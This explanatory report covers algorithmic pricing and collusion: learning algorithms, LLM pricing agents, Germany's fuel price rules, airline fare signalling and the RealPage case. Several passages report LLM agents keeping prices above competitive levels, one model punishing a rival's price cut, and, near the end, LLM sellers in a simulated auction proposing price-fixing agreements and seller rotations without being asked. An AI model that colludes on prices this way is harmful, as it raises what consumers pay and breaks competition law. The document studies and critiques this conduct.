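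Prices can move together even when nobody coordinates them. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied sellers that post independent random prices for a while and then set prices using the demand curves they fitted to the results. If both sellers experimented below the competitive price, both calculate that they should charge more, and their prices rise together. This parallel rise makes customers look less sensitive to price in each seller's data, so both raise their prices further. In the limiting case where the initial experiments are very small and the sellers share the same average starting price, they end at the monopoly price if that starting price was below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If it was between the two, their prices stay where they started.

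Baek and colleagues also simulated the method using demand estimates from Greater Boston's rental housing market. Simulated rents quickly rose above the competitive benchmark across a broad range of starting conditions. The researchers treated the rents that landlords actually charged as competitive, so the simulation gives no evidence on whether real rents were too high.

Sellers that leave rivals' prices out of their demand curves can correct the resulting error by continuing to experiment with prices. Wu and Zeevi show that if the sellers' random price changes fade too fast, prices can settle at many different levels. Three runs of their simulation with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and in between. If the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the sellers keep losing some revenue to the experiments.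 A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand curve avoids this loss, and its presence also brings the market to the competitive price.

Wu and Zeevi find that sellers that take their rivals' prices into account earn more than sellers that ignore them. In their model, every seller therefore has a reason to start doing so, and the high prices should not last. Baek and colleagues argue that many firms cannot see their rivals' prices in real time, or prefer the simpler calculation that leaves them out. Whether high prices last in a given market depends on what its sellers can observe and how their software uses that information.

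| Cause of high prices | What keeps a seller from cutting its price | Settings that remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | The rival would respond, and the cut would lose money | No memory of past prices, or a low discount factor |
| Correlated learning errors | Outdated estimates make the high price look better than it is | Equal updating speed for all prices, or feedback on what other prices would have earned |
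| Too little exploration | The seller's own data make customers look less sensitive to price than they are | Steady, independent price experiments, or a demand curve that includes rivals' prices |

Experimenting with prices can counter one cause of high prices but strengthen another. Wu and Zeevi's sellers return to the competitive price when they experiment steadily. In the experiment with two Q-learners, however, profits tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively before settling down, because an algorithm has to try many responses to a price cut before it can learn an effective one.

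### Language models as pricing agents

Language models do not need the hundreds of thousands of practice periods that Q-learning does. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 periods.

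In each period, the agent receives a prompt containing its unit cost, a price ceiling, and the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods. Its stated goal is to maximize long-run profit. The agent explains its reasoning, writes plans and insights for its next turn, and sets a price. The prompt does not include the demand formula, any mention of punishment, or the fact that the rival is also a machine. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

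The researchers compared two versions of the opening instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeats the instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encourages risky or aggressive experiments and includes the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the one that stresses profit. There, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the two sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked them, agents given the profit version already knew that a lower price usually sells more, so the statement about selling more changed what the agents paid attention to without giving them new information.

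To explain the high prices, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is causal evidence that a plan to avoid price wars raises prices, but it doesn't show that a rival would actually retaliate.

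To look for actual retaliation, the researchers ran a regression on the observed prices. When one seller lowered its price, the other tended to follow, and the effect faded over several periods. This pattern was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices. It is consistent with rewards and punishments, but also with two sellers merely adjusting to each other. The forced price cuts described below can distinguish between these explanations.

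Both groups of GPT-4 agents traded in the same market under the same rules, but a difference of a few words in the sellers' private instructions changed prices by a large amount. High prices alone are therefore not enough evidence to blame a market rule. A marketplace operator who sees only prices could not tell which prompt the sellers had used.

### When the sellers differ

Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents, but real competitors may buy different software and give it different instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies such differences one at a time, using agents that run on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers varied patience by telling an agent to maximise profits over a long or a short horizon, and varied access to data by restricting how much one agent could see of its rival's past prices.

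| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted LLM agents | about 0% |
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents with unequal data | 7% |
| One patient LLM agent and one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient LLM agent and one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
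| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The results for patience and data both agree with the theory of repeated games. Data matters in that theory because a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot reliably detect a price cut, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish one.

The increase from 22 to 36 per cent with a third seller is surprising because more competitors should make high prices harder to sustain. Part of the explanation may be that the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices also widens as sellers are added. In the logit market of the Q-learning experiment, the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price with two sellers, 46 per cent with three and 54 per cent with four. If the gap is similar in the DeepSeek market, 22 per cent with two sellers and 36 per cent with three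 are both between 70 and 80 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. The widening gap cannot explain the low figures for four and five sellers. Those may be partly due to the experiment being too short, since each additional seller slowed the agents' coordination, and five sellers had not coordinated by the end.

Differences in model size did not lower prices. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, led by setting the high price, and the 14-billion-parameter model followed. But the pair took much longer to settle than two models of the same size.

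*Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, goes further by mixing models from different companies. It places four sellers in the logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller runs on the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The study tests eleven combinations, which consist of four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of every model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods.

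In markets where all sellers used the same model, the average profit index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT index was negative because the sellers priced too high, not because they competed. Their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price that customers left the market, and their prices never settled.

Mixing models did not generally lower profits. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit index of 0.92, the highest of all combinations, and two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73. Claude and DeepSeek reached only 0.33, and the market with all four models averaged 0.02. These differences arose largely in the first 30 periods. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices, which barely changed after about 30 periods. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle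 at a higher price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, and the sellers earned less than half of the competitive profit while describing their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Prices stabilized in 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices changing in most markets.

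The sellers that raised the price earned less than the sellers that undercut them. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and that small discount brought DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. After the 30th period, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller 18 per cent. Prices stayed high despite the undercutting, so they do not appear to result from sellers punishing rivals that undercut them.

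The evidence for some of these effects is weak. After correcting for the seven comparisons, most of the individual differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance, and the result for Gemini with GPT changed sign between two batches of runs. The result for the market with all four models is the most reliable. The models tested were also far weaker than the best models now on sale, and the ranking could change with the next release. The finding most likely to last is that one seller's model can determine whether a whole market settles, and at what price.

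### Testing for enforcement

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* measures only prices, on the grounds that high prices harm consumers whatever causes them and that nobody can reliably read a language model's motives. This approach is reasonable for measuring harm but less helpful for deciding what to do about it, because the same price can result from a threat, an error or a habit.

Tran and Yu designed their audit to distinguish these cases without inferring motives. The main test forces a price cut in a copy of the market, as described in the background section. The rival counts as an enforcer only if it responds more strongly than its short-term interest requires and the cut loses money.

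Three further checks guard against false conclusions. First, the researchers test agents that have no reason to punish, such as one that values only the current period. If these agents set prices just as high, punishment is not needed to explain the high prices. Second, the researchers multiply all prices and costs by ten, as if the market had changed its currency. Every equilibrium, collusive or not, keeps the same index under this change, so if the index changes, the agents are following a habit tied to particular numbers. Third, the researchers run the audit on agents told to punish, to confirm that it detects them.

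Q-learners learned to punish deviations in the pricing game, but not in a second market, where traders with private information about an asset's value choose how much to buy or sell. There the Q-learners traded so cautiously that they closed 86 per cent of the gap between competition and a cartel, yet a trader that deviated gained by it and the others did not respond. Learners that ignored the future traded even less. The caution came from a learning error. Random noise sometimes made aggressive orders look bad, and the algorithms then stopped trying them. The effect disappeared when the algorithms received feedback on what other orders would have earned.

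Of the nine prompted language models that set prices in the audit, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. When the rival cut its price by 10 per cent, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that their results still hold with GPT-5.2. The audit's sessions were shorter than theirs, and in two of them prices were still falling after 100 periods, which may explain part of the difference.

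Most of the other models followed fixed rules that did not depend on the rival. Under Tran and Yu's own prompt, switching the currency changed the price index of six out of seven agents. The index for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Both values suggest a cartel, but an agent with a strategy would have had the same index in both currencies. Similarly, trading agents without step-by-step reasoning hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of other trading in the market, so the same behavior looked highly competitive in a quiet market and more restrained than a cartel in a busy one.

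The agents' written responses were not a reliable guide to how they set prices. Open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated. The regression test can also be misleading. When Tran and Yu applied it to an agent that gave no weight to the future, the result still looked like punishment, because such an agent also lowers its price when its rival does.

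Training can produce real but weak enforcement of high prices. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a scripted rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. Two copies of that model then charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Two copies of a model trained against a price-matching rival earned practically the same, but did not respond to price cuts at all. In the first pair, a 10 per cent cut lost money in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent still paid. An observer could not have told from prices or profits alone which pair enforced its prices.

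The audit forces a price cut for only one period, so it would miss a seller that punishes only large or persistent undercutting. It also needs a market that can be copied. For software in commercial use, an investigator would have to build a replica or compare many similar markets, which would give less precise results. Punishment was rare among the language models in the study, except for GPT-5.2, one of the more capable. But most of the models were small, so this finding may not hold for stronger ones.

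### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Suppose a new seller enters a market with high prices and undercuts everyone. If the incumbents punish the cut, the newcomer loses money and has a reason to go along with the high prices. To bring prices down, something then has to weaken the punishment, for example by making cuts harder to detect or more profitable before the incumbents respond. If the incumbents only follow a fixed markup, the newcomer keeps its extra customers and high prices become costly for the incumbents. In that case, entry or a single seller that keeps testing lower prices may be enough to bring prices down.

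Giving sellers more information can prevent high prices or help sustain them. Data on what other prices would have earned corrects the errors that Banchio and Mantegazza describe, and data on rivals' prices lets Wu and Zeevi's sellers estimate demand properly. But sellers need to see price cuts to punish them, and the DeepSeek agents kept prices higher when both could see such cuts. A marketplace that publishes every seller's price to correct a learning error could therefore help sellers with a longer memory enforce a high price.

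When a price results from a language model's tendency to choose round numbers or from a phrase in its prompt, a new market rule may do little to change it. The seller or the model's supplier can change the prompt, test the agent in several currencies or replace the agent. Sellers have some incentive to do so when the tendency costs them money, as it did for the Gemini sellers that settled at 3.00, but none when it raises everyone's profits.

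### People who overrule the algorithm

All these simulations assume that firms let software set their prices and never take back control. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to delegate. The 300 participants played in pairs, each setting a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split evenly if prices were equal. Each participant played five games, and after each round a game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing.

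The researchers offered some participants a fully trained Q-learning algorithm. It charges 4 as long as both sellers do. After any price cut, it charges 1 until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. Two copies each earn the monopoly profit of 120 per round, and nobody can earn more by undercutting the algorithm. Participants practised against it and knew how it had performed in an earlier experiment.

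One group set all prices by hand. In a second group, participants could delegate pricing to the algorithm, but only for a whole game at a time. In a third, the algorithm only recommended prices, and participants could override it in every round. Between 45 and 86 per cent chose to use the algorithm, depending on the group and the game, and more did so when they could override it. In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to about 3.2, compared with 2.5 without an algorithm. By the fifth game, the average was highest without an algorithm, at 3.1, compared with 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with recommendations.

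With full delegation, problems arose when only one of the two sellers used the algorithm. In about a third of these markets, the other seller undercut the algorithm by charging 3, matched its punishment price of 1 for one round, and undercut it again once it returned to 4. This strategy earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from staying at 4, but it leaves the algorithm's user with an average of only 15. The researchers conclude that many participants cared more about beating their opponent than about their own profit. Users who had been undercut this way had reason to give up the algorithm in later games, even though using it earned more on average whatever the other seller did.

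Recommendations also failed because participants often didn't follow them. When the algorithm advised the punishment price of 1, participants charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases. The algorithm ends the punishment only after both sellers have charged 1, so charging more prolonged it, in one case to 21 rounds. When the algorithm advised 4, participants frequently undercut. People without an algorithm got better at keeping prices high from one game to the next.

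The laboratory participants earned about 19 euros each, and a company's pricing manager may be less willing than they were to lose money to spite a competitor. The algorithm was also fixed, so it could not learn to deal with the undercutting. Still, the price was 4 in every round when both sellers delegated fully, but usually not when at least one person kept control. Normann and colleagues note a similar pattern among German petrol stations, where margins in local duopolies were higher when both stations used pricing software but not when only one did.

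## Rules on what sellers can see, say and change

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and since April 2026 they may raise prices only at noon. Stations still set their own prices, but both rules affect how quickly rivals learn of a price cut and how long the cut lasts, and therefore how much a station gains by undercutting. A message channel between sellers, by contrast, mainly makes it easier to propose a price increase.

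### How each rule changes the incentives

In the two-seller game from the background section, both sellers earn 10 at the high price, an undercutter earns 16, and both earn 6 in a price war. They can sustain the high price if their discount factor δ is at least 0.6, provided that a rival responds to a cut in the next period. If the rival needs k periods to notice the cut, the undercutter earns 16 in each of them. Keeping the high price is then at least as good as undercutting if

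10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + 6δ^k/(1 − δ), or δ^k ≥ 0.6.

To keep prices high, sellers need a δ of at least 0.77 when the delay is two periods and at least 0.88 when it is four. A rule that makes prices visible shortens the delay, so even fairly impatient sellers can keep prices high. This fits the simulations with DeepSeek agents, where prices were lower when one agent saw less of its rival's past prices.

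Customers can use published prices too, so the effect of publishing them depends on whether customers or rivals make more use of them. If customers switch to the cheapest seller more readily, undercutting earns more than 16. Suppose publication cuts the delay from two periods to one. If customers ignore the published prices, the threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.6, and high prices become easier to sustain. If they respond so strongly that an undercutter earns more than about 24, the threshold rises above 0.77, and high prices become harder to sustain.

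Messages leave every profit in this game unchanged, but they reduce the cost of leading a price increase. A seller that raises its price alone during a price war earns 2 instead of 6, so it loses 4 while it waits for its rival. If the rival follows in the next period, each seller gains 4 in every period from then on, which is worth 16 at δ = 0.8. Raising the price first is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least 25 per cent likely to follow. A seller that can announce the increase first, and withdraw it if its rival does not agree, risks nothing. A seller can also use messages to explain how it would respond to a price cut, which lowers the gain that its rival expects from undercutting.

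A rule that fixes when sellers can raise prices makes each price cut last longer. Suppose the game's profits are per hour and a rival matches any cut after 15 minutes. The undercutter gains 1.5 in those 15 minutes. If both sellers can return to the high price after another 15 minutes, the undercutter loses only 1, so the cut pays. If the cut comes at 4 p.m. and nobody can raise prices until noon the next day, the undercutter loses 4 an hour for almost 20 hours, or 79 in total.

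Both stations also have a reason to set a high price at noon, even if neither is trying to collude. A station that starts too high can cut its price within minutes, but one that starts too low has to wait a day to raise it. Automated responses can have a similar effect in online shops. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that differ in how often they can reprice and that use simple algorithms to respond to rivals' prices. In this model, prices can rise even in a competitive equilibrium.

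### A public database of pump prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report their price changes in real time to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which belongs to the Federal Cartel Office. The unit shares the prices with websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. Regulators worried about tacit collusion and high prices, and wanted drivers to be able to find the cheapest station nearby. But stations can also use the data to see what their rivals charge.

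Competition between stations then sped up. Pump prices in Germany jump and then fall gradually as stations undercut one another, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth cycle. According to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), the number of cycles rose from one a day to seven or eight, and by early 2026 stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day. The database may have contributed, and so may pricing software, which became widely available to German stations in 2017. Harrington (2024) reports that many stations adopted a program from a2i Systems.

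Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from their prices. An earlier draft of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which uses the prices of every German station from 2016 to 2018, describes the method in detail. For each station, the researchers looked for abrupt shifts in how many times a day it changed its price, how large those changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted most sharply within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

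Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and find other ways to raise margins. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that influences adoption but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office that supports the software with training or subsidies makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, whatever the conditions at any one of them. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with local broadband quality as the instrument and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

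The published article finds that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The 2021 draft found that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, when both stations adopted, and found no change when only one did.

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the pricing software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, they should have risen at stations without competitors too. One objection to the instrument is that a head office might change its pricing policy in other ways when it buys the software, but a general policy of higher prices should also have raised margins at those stations.

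The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Once both had it, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to respond to an increase. This is consistent with algorithms gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable. But it does not test for enforcement, because the researchers could not force a price cut and measure whether it lost money. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software supplier or fuel brand.

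Every station had to report its prices throughout the study, so the results show what happened when stations adopted software under this rule, but not whether margins would have risen without the rule. To separate the effects of the software and the rule, researchers would need a similar market where stations use the software but cannot see each other's prices so quickly.

### Germany's noon rule

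The Iran war began on 28 February 2026, and fuel prices rose sharply. The German parliament responded with a law that lets stations lower prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. The law took two weeks to pass, which *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) describes as barely enough time for critical evaluation. The Bundestag passed it on 26 March, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, let it pass the next day. It took effect on 1 April.

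The law was meant to make prices more transparent and reduce short-term spikes. According to RTÉ, Economy Minister Katherina Reiche also presented it as a way to limit the effect of soaring energy costs. Austria has had a similar rule since 2011, but it publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of stations, so a station has to be cheap to appear. Germany publishes every price. Jung and colleagues describe the evidence on average prices in Austria as inconclusive.

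A study by the research institutes ZEW and DICE compares margins at about 15,000 German fuel stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. The margin is the pump price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale price in the Amsterdam–Rotterdam–Antwerp trading area. The study uses an interrupted time series, which projects the level and trend from before the rule forward and measures how far margins departed from them afterwards. It adjusts for days of the week, public and school holidays, and permanent differences between stations.

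Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. With all the adjustments, the estimate is 5.7 cents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.2 to 8.3. For diesel it is 2.3 cents, with an interval of about −2.6 to 7.3. The diesel result is not statistically significant, but its interval includes an increase as large as the one for petrol, so it does not show that the rule had no effect on diesel.

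The rule clearly changed how prices moved within the day, from seven or eight peaks to one, at noon. Prices were lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon under the rule, so drivers who can refuel in the morning now know when to do so, while those who need fuel in the early afternoon pay the highest prices. Stations still cut their prices after the noon jump, so the rule did not end competition between them.

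Margins increased most at small chains and independent stations. In the estimate with all the adjustments, petrol margins rose by 6.7 cents at brands with fewer than 50 stations. The increase was about 0.3 cents smaller at medium-sized chains and 0.8 cents smaller at brands with 400 or more stations. In ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, co-author Justus Haucap suggests that large companies raised margins less because they are more likely to attract attention from competition authorities. The study does not test this explanation, and the difference between brands of different sizes is small compared with the total increase.

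Despite these higher margins, about two-thirds of the independent stations in an industry survey wanted to abolish the rule, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). A station can earn more per litre and still lose money if it sells less or can no longer charge high prices at night. Haucap said some stations had changed their opening hours because night-time margins had fallen. The price database does not record how many litres each station sells, so the margin estimates do not show what happened to profits. They also do not show how much more the average driver paid, because some may have switched to refuelling in the morning.

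DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports an analysis by the consumer service Mehr-Tanken. It found about 17,000 increases outside the permitted time between 1 April and 11 May, at 2,995 of 15,240 stations. The head of the independent stations' association blamed slow data connections and the time new prices take to pass through tills, price boards and pumps. Mehr-Tanken had already excluded increases between 11.30 a.m. and 12.30 p.m., so only long delays could explain the rest. Still, the average station made fewer than 3 such increases per 100 days, so the breaches are unlikely to have changed the average result much.

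### The rule, the oil shock and later evidence

The rule began during an unusually large rise in oil prices. Between the end of February and 25 March, E10 petrol rose by almost 28 cents a litre and diesel by 51 cents, according to Federal Cartel Office figures in tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). Petrol prices had adjusted more slowly than diesel prices, so some of the increase in petrol margins after 1 April could be a delayed reaction to the war.

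The rule also started two days before Good Friday, so its effect on prices is hard to separate from that of holiday demand. Paha and Siebert (2026) found that petrol cost almost 3 cents more on the Thursday before Easter than on the day before, and diesel more than 4 cents more. Prices rose by a similar amount between Good Friday and Saturday. The increase around the 1 May holiday in 2025 was much smaller, but Paha and Siebert warn that the noon rule may have affected the Easter figures.

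Jung and colleagues had no control group, because the rule applied to every station in the country on the same day. They give two arguments against other explanations. Their margins subtract wholesale costs, so an increase in the price of oil does not automatically raise them. Also, for two weeks before the rule, petrol margins stayed within about 2 cents of their level the day before it took effect, then rose suddenly. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and settled slightly below 6, so it outlasted the Easter weekend. Diesel margins had moved by as much as 15 cents before the rule, which is why the diesel estimate is so imprecise.

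*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, a later study that used a different statistical method, found that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel. Both studies found an increase for petrol, but they may differ on its size. The ZEW and DICE margin excludes value-added tax, so an increase of 5.7 cents would add about 6.8 cents at the pump. The later study also found that stations passed most of a temporary fuel tax cut on to drivers, which it describes as consistent with a competitive market.

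In its first review in June, the government concluded that prices were steadier but probably no lower (Autohaus, *12-Uhr-Regel*). But the motoring association ADAC reported record price swings within the day (DPA, *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules*, 2026). Both can be true, because prices can change less often but by more. By September, stations were changing prices about 8 times a day instead of 22, and the gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices was 17 cents.

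These later figures suggest that the large jump at noon has become a stable pattern. The evidence that the rule caused the jump is strong, because an oil shock would not move the daily peak to noon. The evidence that the rule raised average petrol margins is good but less certain, and mostly covers the first few weeks. Higher margins were not part of the law's stated aim, so they are plausibly an unintended outcome. None of the studies tests for collusion, and each station's fear of starting the day with too low a price could explain the increase without collusion.

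It is also unclear how much of this pricing is automated. The estimate of about 30 per cent covers the years up to 2018 and was inferred from price patterns, not from a count of software users. Jung and colleagues do not separate stations with pricing software from those without. The noon rule therefore shows how a market with some automated sellers responded, but not whether the software made the response stronger.

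The rule soon lost political support. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that Schleswig-Holstein put a proposal to abolish the rule on the Bundesrat's agenda for 25 September. The state's transport minister, Claus Ruhe Madsen, said that the rule had brought drivers no noticeable relief and that stations used the noon increase to build a buffer for the rest of the day. ADAC also called for the rule's abolition. The economy ministry must report on the rule's effects one year after its introduction.

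Germany's cabinet also agreed on a fuel price cap on 2 December, which still needs the Bundestag's approval. The cap is due to replace the expiring tax cut on 1 January 2027 and run for three months, according to The News International's *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027* (2026). The coalition parties had argued over an earlier draft. The Social Democrats' general secretary said that draft would come too late and let oil companies get around it, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coalition in disagreement over planned fuel price cap* (2026).

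Under the formula described in *Kabinettsbeschluss* (Bukold, 2026), the Market Transparency Unit will calculate each working day the highest price that stations may charge from noon the next day. It will take wholesale prices from Germany's tank-depot regions and add a fixed margin and value-added tax. The margin is 15.3 cents a litre for E5 petrol and 16.1 cents for diesel. Bukold expects the cap to limit the noon jump on many more days than an earlier draft would have done, but also expects stations to lower prices more slowly afterwards. Stations would again be adapting to a rule, since a station that cannot start as high has a reason to stay near its starting price for longer.

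*Geplanter Spritpreisdeckel würde vor allem tägliche Preisspitzen begrenzen* (2026), by the research institute RWI, calculates that the 23 November draft of the cap would have trimmed daily price peaks in 2025 and 2026 but saved an average driver only about 2 to 5 euros a year. The final version is stricter, so it could save drivers more if stations did not adapt. The cap will also give all stations the same published number each day, which they could use as a common target.

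### Airline fares as messages

Sellers can also use a system for publishing prices to send messages about proposed prices. In the early 1990s, US airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they jointly owned. The company passed the fares on to reservation systems and the other airlines. Each entry had standard fields for a fare code, footnotes, and the first and last ticket sale dates.

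These dates had an ordinary purpose, but they also let an airline propose an increase at no cost. It could file a higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks away, so that no passenger could buy it yet, and watch what its rivals filed. It could then go ahead if they matched the increase, or withdraw the fare or postpone the date if they didn't. In the two-seller game, proposing an increase this way removes the loss of 4 that a seller takes when it raises its price alone.

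Airlines could also use the format to send more specific messages. If airline A discounts a route that matters to airline B, B can file a discount on one of A's important routes and link the two fares with matching footnote codes. B can add a last ticket date to its own discount to indicate that it will end the discount if A does the same. A then knows which price cut provoked the response and how to stop it.

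The US Justice Department sued the company and eight airlines in December 1992, alleging that they had used the system to coordinate fares. The case ended in settlements. The final one, in 1994, barred the airlines from announcing most fare increases in advance and restricted the use of last ticket dates and of codes that linked fares. The airlines could still see one another's current fares, but the restrictions limited their ability to negotiate future ones.

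This is only partly an example of an unintended outcome. The format was useful for selling tickets and didn't require airlines to coordinate. But the airlines owned the company that ran the system and benefited from higher fares, so they were unlikely to be surprised by the result. A data standard for AI agents could raise the same doubt about intent if the companies that write it also compete under it.

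### A chat channel for language models

Language models that can write to each other do not need to communicate through codes hidden in fares. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, all of them LLM agents. Each auction had eight rounds. The agents could see past trades but not their rivals' current bids. This form of feedback can itself affect bidding. The agents could also use an optional chat channel. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's total profit and permission to stay silent, but no suggestion to coordinate.

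When a buyer and a seller matched, they traded at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. If a buyer bid 93 and a seller asked for 60, they traded at 76.5. The seller could raise the price to 81.5 by asking for 70, if the two still matched. But a seller that raised its asking price risked losing the buyer to a cheaper rival, so all the sellers could benefit from an agreement not to undercut each other.

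Sellers running on models from every major developer in the test proposed such agreements. They suggested minimum asking prices, urged each other not to go below them, and sometimes took turns making the best offer. In one auction, a Grok 4 seller proposed a rotation and told another seller to sit out when a trade would be unprofitable. These are explicit agreements, or attempts to reach them, rather than tacit collusion.

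Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored the illegality of the conduct out of 10. The score was at least 7 in 75 per cent of games for Grok 4, 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 per cent for GPT-4o. The lowest share was 19 per cent, for a version of Grok 3 without reasoning.

The messages show that the models will propose price-fixing without being asked, but not how much the chat channel raised prices. The post reports no average price effect and no comparison with otherwise identical auctions without chat. Some sellers boasted of higher prices, but valuations differed between games, and a few successes cannot establish an average. Price-fixing is also harder to enforce than to propose, and almost none of the prompted models in Tran and Yu's audit punished price cuts.

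The scores are uncertain. The model that assigned them was also one of the models in the test, and the post reports no check by human lawyers. Its examples also mix different kinds of conduct. With chat between sellers turned off, some sellers made private deals with buyers instead. In one case, a seller asked for 40 and a buyer bid 64 so that they would trade at 52. This exploits the midpoint rule, but it also resembles ordinary bargaining. In another case, which scored 9 out of 10, a seller arranged to trade with a buyer below rival sellers' minimum prices, which may break the auction's rules but undermines a seller cartel.

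The prompt may also have made the agents less cautious, because it described them purely as execution algorithms and told them that another system handled risk checks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A better test would give the same agents the same valuations with and without chat, compare the prices, and then add an instruction to obey competition law. The post proposes adding that instruction in future work.

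### Shared data in the RealPage case

Sellers can also exchange information through a common software supplier, without seeing each other's data or messaging each other. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and occupancy, and that its software used the combined data to recommend rents to each of them.

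Tenants could not use RealPage's private data to find a cheaper flat, the way drivers can use Germany's fuel database to find a cheaper station. Pooling such data can therefore help landlords keep rents high without making tenants more likely to switch. But it does not have to raise rents, because a landlord that learns that nearby buildings have many empty flats has a reason to lower its own rent. The effect depends on what the data contain and how the software uses them.

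*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive who, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5 per cent rent increase in Nashville, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". This admission is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the executive had a commercial reason to emphasise what the software could do for landlords, and rents also depend on incomes, migration and construction.

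The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Under its terms, landlords can keep using the software, but it may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data once they are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

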